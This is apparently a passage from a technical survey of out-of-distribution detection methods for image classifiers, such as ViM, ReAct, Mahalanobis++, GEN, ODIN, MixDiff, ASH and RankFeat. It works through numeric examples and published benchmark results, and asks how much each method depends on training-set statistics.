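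ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, measures this strangeness and adds it to the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, build it in four steps:

1. Shift the features by a constant vector, which comes from the final layer's weights and biases, so that the bias term disappears.
2. Run training images through the network and find the *D* directions in which their shifted features are largest overall. These are the leading eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X*, where each row of *X* holds one image's shifted features, and they span the **principal space**.
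3. For any input, take the part *r* of its shifted features that lies outside the principal space. Its length ‖*r*‖ is the residual.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get a virtual logit, which stands for an extra class, "none of these". Over a sample of training images, α is the average highest logit divided by the average residual, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones.

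The softmax probability of the extra class, "none of these", is the OOD score. The X-ray in the animal classifier example has logits of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, whose exponentials add up to 59. If the training images have an average highest logit of 4.8 and an average residual of 1.2, α is 4.8/1.2 = 4. If the X-ray's residual is 1.5, its virtual logit is 4 × 1.5 = 6.0. The exponential of 6.0 is 403, so the probability of "none of these" is 403/(403 + 59) = 87%. A real cat with the same three logits but a residual of 0.8 has a virtual logit of 3.2, which gives "none of these" a probability of 29%. A detector that used only the logits would give both images the same score.

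An equivalent score, with the sign reversed so that higher means more ID, is

*S*(*x*) = log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ) − α‖*r*‖.

The first term is the energy score. Only the second needs the principal space and α, so comparing ViM with energy alone shows how much those two statistics add. On BiT, a convolutional network, the second term raised average AUROC over four OOD sets from 78.5% to 90.9%. On ViT, a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, it raised the average only from 94.9% to 96.2%. Premise 2 is therefore much more convincing for BiT than for ViT.

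ViM helps least where OOD images have small residuals. With BiT, it came third on iNaturalist, whose images had the smallest residuals of the four sets. Some of the information ViM uses is available without training data, because the weights alone determine which directions don't affect the logits. An older score, NuSA, uses the angle between a feature vector and the directions that affect the logits. With BiT, it reached 95.5% on Textures, not far below the 97.7% for the residual measured from training features.

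### ReAct

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that OOD images often produce very large values in a few features, which can push a logit up and make the network overconfident. Their method, *ReAct*, replaces every feature *z*ⱼ with min(*z*ⱼ, *c*), then computes the logits and a score such as energy as usual. The cap *c* is a percentile of the feature values on ID data, such as the 90th.

Suppose a logit is 0.5 times the first feature, plus 0.5 times the second, plus the third. An OOD image with features (0.4, 0.8, 5.0) has a logit of 5.6, and an ID image with features (0.9, 0.8, 0.9) has a logit of 1.75. Capping each feature at 1 lowers the OOD image's logit to 1.6 and leaves the ID image's at 1.75, so the ID image now has the higher logit, as it should.

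Finding *c* takes no labels. Sun, Guo and Li measured how much its value matters on ResNet-50, using the energy score:

| Percentile | Cap *c* | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 58.4% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% |

An outsider who guessed any cap between 1 and 1.5 would have got most of the benefit on this network, and even a cap of 2.25 was much better than no cap. A cap of 0.5 would have made detection worse than using no cap. The useful range depends on the scale of a network's features, so a cap that works on one network may be useless on another.

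A detector can perform poorly even with access to the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a cap at the 99th percentile worked much better than one at the 90th on BiT and ViT. With the 99th-percentile cap on a third network, RepVGG, average AUROC was 49%, no better than guessing, while the energy score without a cap reached 76%.

### What each detector takes from the training set

The table gives approximate storage for ResNet-50 and ImageNet, at four bytes per number.

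| Detector | What someone must compute from the training set | Labels needed? | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix | Yes | 25 MB, or about 16 MB without the symmetric matrix's duplicate half |
| k-nearest neighbours | The normalised features of every image | No | 10 GB |
| ViM | A principal space of 1,000 directions, and α | No | 8 MB |
| ReAct | One percentile of the feature values | No | 4 bytes |

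Only the Mahalanobis detector needs labels, and the model's predictions may be able to replace them. Wang, Li and colleagues used the network's predicted classes instead of the true ones for KL Matching, a detector that stores the average output probabilities of each class. The same substitution should work reasonably well for the Mahalanobis detector's class means if the classifier is accurate.

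Other very small statistics fall between ReAct's single number and ViM's matrix in size. *WeiPer* (Granz, Heurich and Landgraf) proposes a detector that pools all of an input's feature values into one histogram and compares it with the average histogram of the training images. It does the same with a second histogram, computed using randomly perturbed copies of the final layer's weights. The detector needs only these two average histograms from the training set, and they reveal very little about any one image.

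A detector's storage needs don't predict its computing time. Once they had the features, Wang, Li and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds to compute ViM scores for the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O. Mahalanobis scores took them over 35 minutes on the same processor, because their program had to compute a distance to each of the 1,000 classes.

### When the statistics mislead

The Mahalanobis detector has a reputation for being unreliable on ImageNet, partly because it assumes that each class's features are Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues ran a standard statistical test on the features of each class, and it rejected normality. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the main problem in practice was the length of the feature vectors.

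Nearly all vectors drawn from a Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions have about the same length, because large and small deviations average out. Müller and Hein fitted Gaussians to the features of SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, then drew artificial features from them and compared these with the real ones. The lengths of the real features varied far more, both within classes and between them. The spread of features also differed a lot from class to class, so a single shared covariance matrix fitted poorly.

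Those differences distort the distances. Suppose the cat class has mean (2, 0), and the shared variances are again 4 and 0.25. A plain grey image produces weak activations, say (0.1, 0.1), and a vivid photograph of a cat produces (7, 0). The squared distance is 0.94 for the grey image and 6.25 for the cat, so the detector rates the grey image as more normal. Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors looked normal whether they were ID or OOD. This pattern also explains why Mahalanobis detectors often accept black or single-colour images, which should be the easiest to reject.

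Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. The grey image becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the vivid cat becomes (1, 0). The class mean also points in the direction (1, 0), so the grey image is now farther from it than the cat is. On SwinV2-B, with NINCO as the OOD set, FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also tested 17 kinds of simple synthetic image on three networks. The original detector failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds respectively, while the fixed version failed on none.

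Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, the repair lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made three models worse by two or three points. Two of these were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already roughly what would be expected under a Gaussian, and the third was a ResNet-50. For another ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

These numbers matter for premise 2 when compared with the best data-free score in the same test, the GEN score of Liu and colleagues, which averaged 43.6%. The original Mahalanobis detector beat it by about one point, and the repaired version beat it by almost nine. Judging by this detector, someone without the training set was missing little on average until 2025, when the repair made the same training-set statistics much more useful.

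Combining several layers is another likely cause of some of the detector's worst results. Sun, Guo and Li reported an average AUROC of only 55% for it on ImageNet. Their version included a separately trained classifier, as does the original design, which combines several layers. Wang, Li and colleagues found on BiT that adding earlier layers lowered average AUROC from 87% to 56%, although combining layers had helped on small images. Older comparisons that report a poor score for "Mahalanobis" may therefore have tested the multi-layer version.

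The network also affects which statistics work. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) predicts a shortlist of suitable detectors from eight measurements of a network's features and final-layer weights, such as how tightly each class clusters. The predictor, fitted on one architecture and applied to another, reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80% compared with always using the best single detector. Several of the measurements come from training features, so an outsider lacks both the statistics these detectors use and some of the information needed to choose among them.

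### How small a sample is enough

Losing a training set of 1.2 million images would matter little if a few thousand of them gave nearly the same statistics. Sun, Ming and colleagues tested this for nearest neighbours by keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet features, about 12 images per class, and reducing *k* in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. Average FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% using all the features. On the contrastive network, it was 39.2% compared with 38.5%. The smaller set of features takes up about 100 megabytes instead of 10 gigabytes.

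Wang, Li and colleagues used 200,000 random training images, about a sixth of ImageNet, for ViM and the Mahalanobis detector. They probably needed fewer, but they didn't test how few would be enough. Lee and colleagues reported good detection with small training sets, but they retrained the classifier on each smaller set, so their experiment doesn't show how well a small sample describes a network trained on a large one.

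The covariance matrix can be inverted only if the deviations from the class means cover all 2,048 feature directions. The deviations within each class sum to zero, so one per class is redundant, and a sample with 1,000 classes needs at least 2,048 + 1,000 = 3,048 images. Just above this minimum, the inverse is still extremely noisy. ViM needs at least 1,000 images to define 1,000 principal directions, and in practice several times more.

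Class means are less demanding to estimate. If the Gaussian model holds and the covariance matrix is accurate, an ID image's squared distance from its true class mean averages 2,048, the number of features. Estimating the mean from *n* images adds 2,048/*n* to that average. With 12 images per class, the increase is 171, or about 8%. It affects every class in much the same way, so it should disturb the ranking of inputs less than 8% suggests.

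ReAct needs the least data. Each image supplies 2,048 feature values, so 100 images give over 200,000 values for estimating one percentile. Values from the same image are related, so the estimate is rougher than it would be with that many independent values, but the table of caps shows that a rough estimate is good enough on ResNet-50.

A developer could support nearest-neighbour detection by releasing the stored features of about 12,000 randomly chosen training images. An outsider can't draw this sample without access to the whole training set. Images from another source may differ in style or mix of subjects, and collecting more from that source wouldn't correct the difference.

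## Detectors that use only the model's outputs

The simplest data-free detectors need only a classifier's logits for each input, or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. They add almost no computing time, but each assumes that these values differ in a particular way between ID and OOD inputs, and a user without the training data can't easily check that assumption.

### Highest probability, highest logit and energy

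Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest softmax probability as a detector in 2017, and researchers still use it as the baseline:

*S*(*x*) = max₍c₎ *p*₍c₎

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) states the assumption behind using the maximum softmax probability, which is that ID inputs get high confidence on their true class while OOD inputs get lower confidence on every class. Using the highest logit, *S*(*x*) = max₍c₎ *f*₍c₎, instead assumes that an OOD input doesn't strongly activate any class output. A logit reflects the strength of the evidence for a class, whereas a softmax probability gives only that class's share of the total.

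The energy score adds up the evidence for all the classes:

*S*(*x*) = log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

The name comes from physics, where energy is minus this quantity and low energy is normal. The score assumes that the total evidence is greater for ID inputs. Two sets of logits show how it differs from the highest probability:

| Logits | Highest probability | Highest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
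| (6, 1, 0) | 99.1% | 6 | 6.01 |
| (10, 5, 4) | 99.1% | 10 | 10.01 |

Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, but the other two scores differ by 4.

The logarithm of the highest probability equals the highest logit minus the energy score. For the first row, 6 − 6.009 = −0.009, and exp(−0.009) is 0.991. *VOLTA* (2026) describes the same relationship, treating log confidence as the energy score of logits shifted by their maximum. If ID inputs have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score than OOD inputs, the subtraction cancels much of the difference a detector could have used.

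This argument for energy works only if the overall level of the logits carries information. Liu and colleagues note that the energy score can be read as the logarithm of the data's probability density, up to a constant, which would make it close to an ideal detector. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this reading. Adding 4 to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged, so the loss doesn't directly push the network to put cats at 10 and X-rays at 6. Many networks do produce larger logits for ID images, but only experiments can show how reliably they do so.

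Energy has another weakness when there are many classes. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives one image a logit of 9 for the top class and 0 for every other class, and gives another image 8 for the top class and 2 for every other class. The energy scores are 9.12 and 9.25, so the second image looks more normal, although its highest probability is only 29%, against 89% for the first. The second image's 999 weak logits together contribute more to its score than the strong one does. In Liu and colleagues' tests, energy worked better on most networks when they computed it from only the largest logits.

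### GEN's generalized entropy

The highest probability ignores how the rest of the probability is spread over the other classes. GEN, short for generalized entropy, takes this into account:

*S*(*x*) = −Σ *p*ⱼ^γ (1 − *p*ⱼ)^γ, summed over the *M* most probable classes

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1. A class with a probability of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the sum. A completely certain prediction therefore scores zero, the highest possible value, and any uncertainty makes the score negative.

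Take two predictions from the classifier of cats, dogs and horses, with γ = 0.1:

| Probabilities | Terms in the sum | GEN score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.786 + 0.737 + 0.737 | −2.26 |
| (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) | 0.786 + 0.785 + 0.501 | −2.07 |

A classifier that chooses among three animals might give its top choice a probability of 0.9 for two different images. GEN rates an image as more normal if nearly all of the remaining probability falls on one alternative, as it might for a cat that looks slightly like a dog. It rates an image as less normal if the remaining probability is split between the other two animals, because the classifier can't rule out either.

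Liu and colleagues reason that inputs close to the training data should produce nearly certain predictions, because common training losses are lowest when the network puts all the probability on one class. Small departures from certainty are then evidence of an unfamiliar input, and the score magnifies them when γ is low. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.50 to the sum, and the most any class can add is 0.87.

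This sensitivity is also why GEN keeps only the top classes. Suppose a 1,000-class network gives each of its 900 least likely classes a probability of one in a million. Together they hold less than 0.1% of the probability, but they add 226 to the sum. Halving each of their probabilities would lower the sum by about 15, while a fall in the top class's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 would change its term by less than 0.1. Random variation among very unlikely classes would therefore outweigh the useful part of the score. Liu and colleagues keep the top 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

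### ODIN

ODIN starts from the highest softmax probability and changes the calculation in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature *T*, and it alters the image slightly before scoring it:

*x̃* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ log *p*max(*x*; *T*))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows which way to change each pixel to raise the highest probability. ODIN moves every pixel a small step ε in that direction and runs the network again. The method relies on this step raising confidence more for ID images than for OOD ones.

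A high temperature changes what the probability measures. When *T* is much larger than the logits, exp(*f*/*T*) is approximately 1 + *f*/*T*, and with *C* classes the highest probability is approximately

(1/*C*) × (1 + (highest logit − average logit)/*T*).

The score then ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. It still can't separate the logits (6, 1, 0) from (10, 5, 4), because both have the same gap.

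ODIN needs no training-set statistics, but it needs gradients, which in practice means having the weights. It also has two settings to choose, the temperature *T* and the step size, and Liu and colleagues point out that choosing *T* requires OOD samples. Krumpl and colleagues tried four temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and two step sizes, using a validation set of both ID and OOD images.

### The 2023 experiment with GEN

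Output-based detectors had existed for six years when Liu and colleagues set out to see how well a detector could do using only softmax probabilities. They tested their detector, GEN, on six ImageNet classifiers, three convolutional networks and three vision transformers, with four OOD sets: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. They then tested it on SUN and Places, which they hadn't used when choosing its settings. The table gives their averages over the six classifiers.

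| Score | Needs | AUROC, four OOD sets | FPR95, four OOD sets | AUROC, SUN and Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Probabilities | 81.6% | 61.5% | 83.1% |
| Highest logit | Logits | 81.9% | 57.9% | 80.7% |
| Energy | Logits | 80.1% | 61.1% | 78.1% |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | 82.0% | 57.4% | not reported |
| Shannon entropy | Probabilities | 83.1% | 57.6% | not reported |
| GEN | Probabilities | 85.7% | 54.5% | 83.9% |
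| ViM | Training-set statistics | 90.5% | 44.3% | 83.5% |
| GEN × residual | Training-set statistics | 90.6% | 44.2% | 86.7% |

GEN had the best average of the data-free scores. The paper's abstract reports a lead of at least 3.5 points in AUROC, but that leaves out Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Entropy was only 2.7 points behind GEN, though it is decades older and has no γ to set.

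The lead over the highest probability also shrank, from 4.2 points on the original four sets to 0.8 on SUN and Places. Part of the drop may come from the kind of image, since both new sets consist of scenes. But a drop is also expected if results on the original four sets influenced the choice of settings, so 0.8 points is probably the better estimate of what a new user would gain on similar images.

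GEN's consistency is more impressive than its average. It had a higher AUROC than the highest probability on all six classifiers. Energy did worse than the highest probability on three of the six, and its AUROC ranged from 71% on ResNet-50-D to 95% on ViT, where it slightly beat GEN. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, describes energy as a parameter-free improvement over the softmax baseline, but whether it is an improvement depends on the network, and a user with no data can't find out whether it is one on theirs.

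The last row of the table combines GEN with the residual from ViM, the part of the features that lies outside the directions common in training. Multiplying the two raised average AUROC by almost five points. Liu and colleagues had given as one reason for using outputs alone the theory of "neural collapse", according to which the features late in training contain very little that the logits don't. The improvement from adding the residual is good evidence that the features still contained a lot of information missing from the logits. It also supports premise 2, that strong detectors need training-set statistics, although ViM, which also uses them, did no better than GEN on SUN and Places.

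### What later tests found

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 655 unusually difficult images from ImageNet's own validation set. None of these images belongs to any ImageNet class, but the original annotators had mistakenly assigned each of them to one. For example, they labeled a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, as an "electric ray". The images also share the style of the in-distribution images.

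GEN had a higher AUROC than the highest-probability, highest-logit and energy detectors on seven of eight networks, usually by less than two points, but energy had a lower FPR95 than GEN on six of the eight. Energy might therefore be the better choice for a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, and GEN for a good overall ranking.

Neither GEN nor the best detector based on training-data statistics was good enough to rely on. On EVA02-L, one of the strongest networks, GEN accepted 67% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images (the FPR95). The best statistics-based detector accepted 65%, so the training data helped very little by that measure, though it raised AUROC from 78% to 84%. The lowest FPR95 for any combination of network and detector was 64%.

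Training recipes also matter. Krumpl and colleagues found that methods such as MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images, raise accuracy but narrow the range of the highest logits, so those of ID and OOD images overlap more. GEN's AUROC barely fell on the most accurate of their 56 networks, while the detector that uses the highest probability ranked among the lower ones on average. They tuned GEN separately for each network, using both ID and OOD images, so an outsider may not get quite the same stability.

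The ranking changes again with the task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors, mostly on small images. On convolutional networks, energy and the highest logit were the most consistently strong detectors of OOD images close to the training classes. GEN and the highest probability were among the best at catching ID images that the classifier had got wrong. On vision transformers, the best OOD detectors were mostly statistics-based ones that measure how badly a typical subspace fits the features.

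### Confident mistakes

The main objection to all these detectors is that classifiers can be overconfident. If a classifier labels an X-ray a cat with 93% confidence, its confidence seems useless for detecting that the X-ray is out of distribution.

But a detector only has to rank inputs. If real cats usually get 99.9%, then 93% is low, and a threshold of 95% would catch the X-ray. Overconfidence makes the detector fail when OOD inputs get as much confidence as ID inputs, which happens much more often with some kinds of image than with others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the highest probability separated ImageNet from iNaturalist with an average AUROC of 90% but reached only 67% on ImageNet-O. The images in ImageNet-O were picked because a ResNet-50 gave them a confident wrong label, so the 67% measures how the detector does on its worst cases and doesn't indicate how common they are.

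The choice of ID images matters just as much. Krumpl and colleagues tested the highest probability as a detector separately on ID images that the classifier labelled correctly and on those it got wrong. Across their 56 networks, its AUROC against OOD images averaged 90.7% for the correct ones and 67.7% for the wrong ones. The nearest-neighbour detector, which uses stored training features, averaged 89.1% and 84.0%. Confidence is therefore about as good as stored features at separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images. It does much worse with misclassified ID images, which also get low confidence.

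The overall AUROC depends on how common the difficult ones are. For a classifier with these two figures that labels 75% of its ID images correctly, it is

0.75 × 90.7% + 0.25 × 67.7% = 85%.

At 90% accuracy it would be 88%. Whether low scores on misclassified images count as failures depends on the use. A hospital that sends every flagged scan to a radiologist would want misclassified scans flagged too, but a biologist looking for new species would have to sort through photographs of known ones.

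How well confidence detects out-of-distribution images can also depend on luck in training. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports repeated training runs on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. With the usual loss function, some runs produced networks that gave very confident labels to photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like any CIFAR-10 class. AUROC on the house numbers, using the entropy of the probabilities, averaged 88% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. On CIFAR-100, whose images are much more like CIFAR-10's, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. Someone who downloads a finished network gets the result of one run, and may not be able to tell from its accuracy on normal images whether that run produced an overconfident network.

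### Scoring through a paid interface

Someone who rents a model can't compute gradients or features and has to work with whatever the provider returns.

| The interface returns | Scores the user can compute |
|---|---|
| All logits | Highest probability, highest logit, energy, entropy, GEN |
| All probabilities | Highest probability, entropy, GEN |
| The five highest probabilities | Highest probability, GEN with *M* = 5 |
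| A label only | None from a single query |

GEN still works with an interface that lists only the top few classes, although *M* = 5 is much smaller than the 100 that Liu and colleagues recommend for ImageNet.

Rounding is a less obvious problem. If an interface rounds probabilities to two decimals, (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) becomes (0.90, 0.10, 0.00), and its GEN score at γ = 0.1 rises from −2.07 to −1.57. The score of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) stays at −2.26, so rounding alone more than triples the gap between the two scores.

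Providers may also divide the logits by a temperature before computing probabilities, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues simulated this on a Swin network. Dividing the logits by 0.2, which makes the probabilities more extreme, cut the AUROC of the highest probability from 88% to 78%. Dividing them by 2 raised it by one point. GEN's AUROC was less sensitive, and the highest logit's AUROC did not change, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves the images ranked in the same order.

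These methods assume an interface to a classifier. An interface to a language model that returns only generated text provides none of the numbers they need. Some interfaces also return probabilities for the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), but those describe how a sentence might continue and don't give a probability for each class in a fixed list. The provider decides what users receive, and a detector built on probabilities stops working if the provider withdraws them.

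### MixDiff

A user who can't look inside a model can still change what goes into it. Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024), in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, use this to check whether a confident prediction is fragile. Their method, MixDiff, works as follows:

1. Send the input to the model and note the predicted class.
2. Take a few known examples of that class and blend each with an unrelated image, pixel by pixel. Send in the blends, average the outputs and compute an uncertainty score, such as entropy.
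3. Blend the input with the same unrelated image in the same proportion, send it in and compute its uncertainty.
4. Subtract the known examples' uncertainty from the input's. Repeat with other unrelated images and proportions, and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by a constant and add it to the uncertainty of the original, unblended input. A high total suggests an OOD input.

In one example, a classifier that has a class for buses but not for trains confidently labels a photograph of a train "bus". Blending a camel into the photograph sharply lowers its confidence in that label, while blending the same camel into a photograph of a real bus lowers it less. The idea is that the train is labeled a bus because of a few misleading features, which don't survive the blending as well as the many features of a real bus.

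Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially gives both the train photograph and the real bus photograph a 95% probability of "bus". After blending, the highest probability is 45% for the train and 75% for the bus. If uncertainty is one minus the highest probability, the train now scores 0.55 and the bus 0.25, a difference of 0.30.

MixDiff needs a small reference set of known examples, so it isn't data-free. The examples can come from the user's own collection. They didn't need labels in the experiments, where choosing examples whose model outputs resembled the input's worked almost as well as using labels.

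Lee, Byun and colleagues tested MixDiff with CLIP as the classifier on five tests built from small-image datasets, with some classes treated as unknown. Using only the model's probabilities, MixDiff raised the average AUROC of entropy from 89.1% to 89.9%, and that of the highest probability from 87.5% to 88.9%. Almost all of the gain came from the comparison with known examples. When they blended the input but skipped that comparison, AUROC was 89.0%, slightly below plain entropy. On four text datasets, where they blended two chatbot requests by joining them end to end, MixDiff improved entropy by only 0.4 points.

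These gains are small for the number of extra queries required. Each unrelated image and each blending proportion adds queries, so even a version with two unrelated images and one proportion triples the number of queries per input. The user can do the computation for the known examples once and reuse it. For someone who already receives probabilities, entropy or GEN alone gives most of the benefit with a third of the queries.

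MixDiff also offers limited protection against deliberate attacks. When an attacker made tiny changes to OOD images to raise the model's confidence, the AUROC of entropy on the CIFAR-10 test fell from 90% to 14%. Adding MixDiff brought it to 32%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

MixDiff is most useful when the interface returns only a label and the other scores can't be computed. It then compares how often blending changes the input's label with how often it changes the labels of known examples. This gave an average AUROC of 63%, against 50% for random scores. At that level, a random OOD image would still score as more normal than a random ID image more than a third of the time.

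## Detectors that use the weights and internal activations

Someone who downloads a model can see its weights and every activation it computes between the pixels and the logits. Training sets the weights, so they contain information about the training data even if the developer has published none of it. Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, studied detection with no example images, partly because its limits would show how much information about the training distribution an ordinary network contains.

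### Reshaping one input's activations

ASH, short for activation shaping, changes an input's features before the final layer turns them into logits. It resembles ReAct, which caps large features at a value measured on ID data, but ASH takes its cut-off from the input itself. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe three versions, which all work in the same order:

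1. Find the *p*-th percentile of the input's own features and set everything below it to zero. With *p* = 90, only the largest tenth of the features survive.
2. Adjust the survivors. ASH-P leaves them alone. ASH-B gives them all the same value, which is the sum of the original features divided by the number of survivors. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(*s*₁/*s*₂), where *s*₁ is the sum of all the original features and *s*₂ is the sum of the survivors.
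3. Compute the logits from the result and take the energy score.

Here is what each version does to two inputs with five features, when *p* = 60 and two features survive:

| | Original features | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky input | (6, 2, 1, 1, 0) | (6, 2, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | (20.9, 7.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Even input | (3, 3, 2, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0) | (15.9, 15.9, 0, 0, 0) |

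Both inputs' features total 10 before pruning. Pruning alone leaves 8 for the spiky input and 6 for the even one. ASH-S reverses the order, giving 27.9 and 31.8, because its multiplier is larger when the remaining features hold a smaller share of the original total. Larger features tend to produce larger logits and a higher energy score, so ASH-S favours inputs whose activation is spread widely. That should help if OOD images often produce a few very large features, as the ReAct paper reports.

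The test results fit this account. The table gives averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, with ImageNet as the ID data.

| Score | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | MobileNet AUROC | MobileNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 86.2% | 58.4% | 84.9% | 62.4% |
| ASH-P | 89.0% | 50.3% | 87.3% | 57.2% |
| ReAct (needs ID data) | 93.0% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 45.0% |
| ASH-B | 95.1% | 22.7% | 92.1% | 35.7% |
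| ASH-S | 95.1% | 22.8% | 91.0% | 38.7% |

On ResNet-50, pruning alone produced about a third of the improvement over energy. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) cites a later analysis that also concluded that ASH works mainly through scaling.

ASH-B and ASH-S beat ReAct on both networks without using any training data, which counts against premise 2, that strong detectors need training-set statistics. The user still has to choose *p*. Djurisic and colleagues used 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S on ImageNet, and found performance fairly steady between 60 and 90. A bigger restriction is that both networks produce only non-negative features. In a network whose features can be negative, as in many vision transformers, *s*₂ may be near zero or negative, and *s*₁/*s*₂ no longer measures how spread out the activation is.

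RankFeat makes its change earlier, before the network averages its activations over the positions in the image. At that stage the activations form a matrix *X* with one row per channel (a detector for one visual pattern) and one column per position. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of components,

*X* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

in decreasing order of size. Within one component, every position has the same mix of channels, only stronger or weaker. RankFeat subtracts the largest component, passes *X* − *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ through the rest of the network and computes the energy score.

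Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. If the activations are (6, 2) at one position and (3, 1) at the other, the channels have the same 3-to-1 ratio at both positions, so a single component accounts for the whole matrix and RankFeat removes all of it. If the activations are (3, 0) and (0, 2), RankFeat removes the 3 and leaves the 2.

Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), in *RankFeat*, found that the largest component of the feature matrix tends to be much larger for OOD images than for ID images, while the other components are about the same size. On a BiT network, removing the largest component from two layers and combining the results raised average AUROC to 92.2%, from 82.7% for the plain energy score. They conclude that this component makes the network overconfident about OOD images.

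One of their own experiments casts doubt on that explanation. If the largest component caused the problem, keeping only that component should make detection worse than leaving the activations unchanged. Instead, keeping only that component raised AUROC to 86.3%, nearly as high as the 87.8% they got by removing it from the same layer.

RankFeat also transfers badly. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that RankFeat averaged 53% AUROC on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, barely better than guessing, compared with 84% for energy. On a 200-class version of ImageNet with a smaller network, RankFeat scored 44%.

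A follow-up, *RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Wang and Sebe, 2023), removes the largest component from a layer's weights, which takes one calculation per model instead of one per input. Combined with ASH, this reached an AUROC of 97.1% on ImageNet. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) adjusts the leading weight components with further training, which requires ID data. This method improved detection by highest probability and by RankWeight, but gave mixed results with Mahalanobis distance.

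### Averages already in the file

A batch-normalisation layer stores a mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for each channel, which a detector can use to check whether a new image produces unusual activations. Begon and Geurts standardise each activation *a* as (*a* − *μ*)/*σ*, average the results over all positions in a channel, square that average, and then average the squares over every channel in the network. An ordinary input should score close to zero.

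They also tried a weight-based indicator, the angle between an image's features and the predicted class's row of the final weight matrix. A small angle suggests an ID input because, for the training loss to be small, an image's features have to produce a large logit for the right class. To do that, they have to point in roughly the same direction as that class's row.

The table gives the AUROC of these indicators on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet consists of small photographs of everyday things, much like CIFAR-10.

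| Indicator | Random noise | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the stored means | 100% | 80% | 34% |
| Angle to the predicted class's weights | 92% | 93% | 88% |
| Highest softmax probability | 89% | 92% | 87% |
| Sum of several indicators | 98% | 98% | 89% |

Distance from the stored means detected noise very well but did worse than chance on Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs usually lay closer to the means than CIFAR-10's own test images did. Each mean covers all the classes together, so a photograph of an unfamiliar object can have normal channel averages if its colours, edges and textures are ordinary.

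The last row shows a way to combine indicators without ID data. Indicators have very different scales, so Begon and Geurts had to standardise them before adding them, which normally takes ID images. They instead used random noise images, which anyone can generate. Compared with the highest probability, the sum scored six to nine points higher on the two easy test sets but less than two points higher on Tiny ImageNet.

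In *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021) subtract each channel's stored mean from the input's average activation in that channel. The average size of these differences separated CIFAR-10 images from photos of house numbers with an AUROC of 99.9%, without any training or tuning.

But that result used batches of four images from the same source. Averaging over four images removes much of the variation between individual images, and a user whose inputs arrive one at a time from different sources can't do this. To score single images, Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier on the differences, using ID examples and either OOD examples or ID images with shuffled pixels. They also tested a version with only 25 examples of each kind. So the single-image detector needs a reference set, even though obtaining the training-set means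 takes no extra data.

### Is a detector that reads these averages data-free?

Detectors that use the stored means count as data-free because the means come with the released model. The means are derived from training images, but so are the weights, and excluding everything derived from the training set would leave no data-free detectors.

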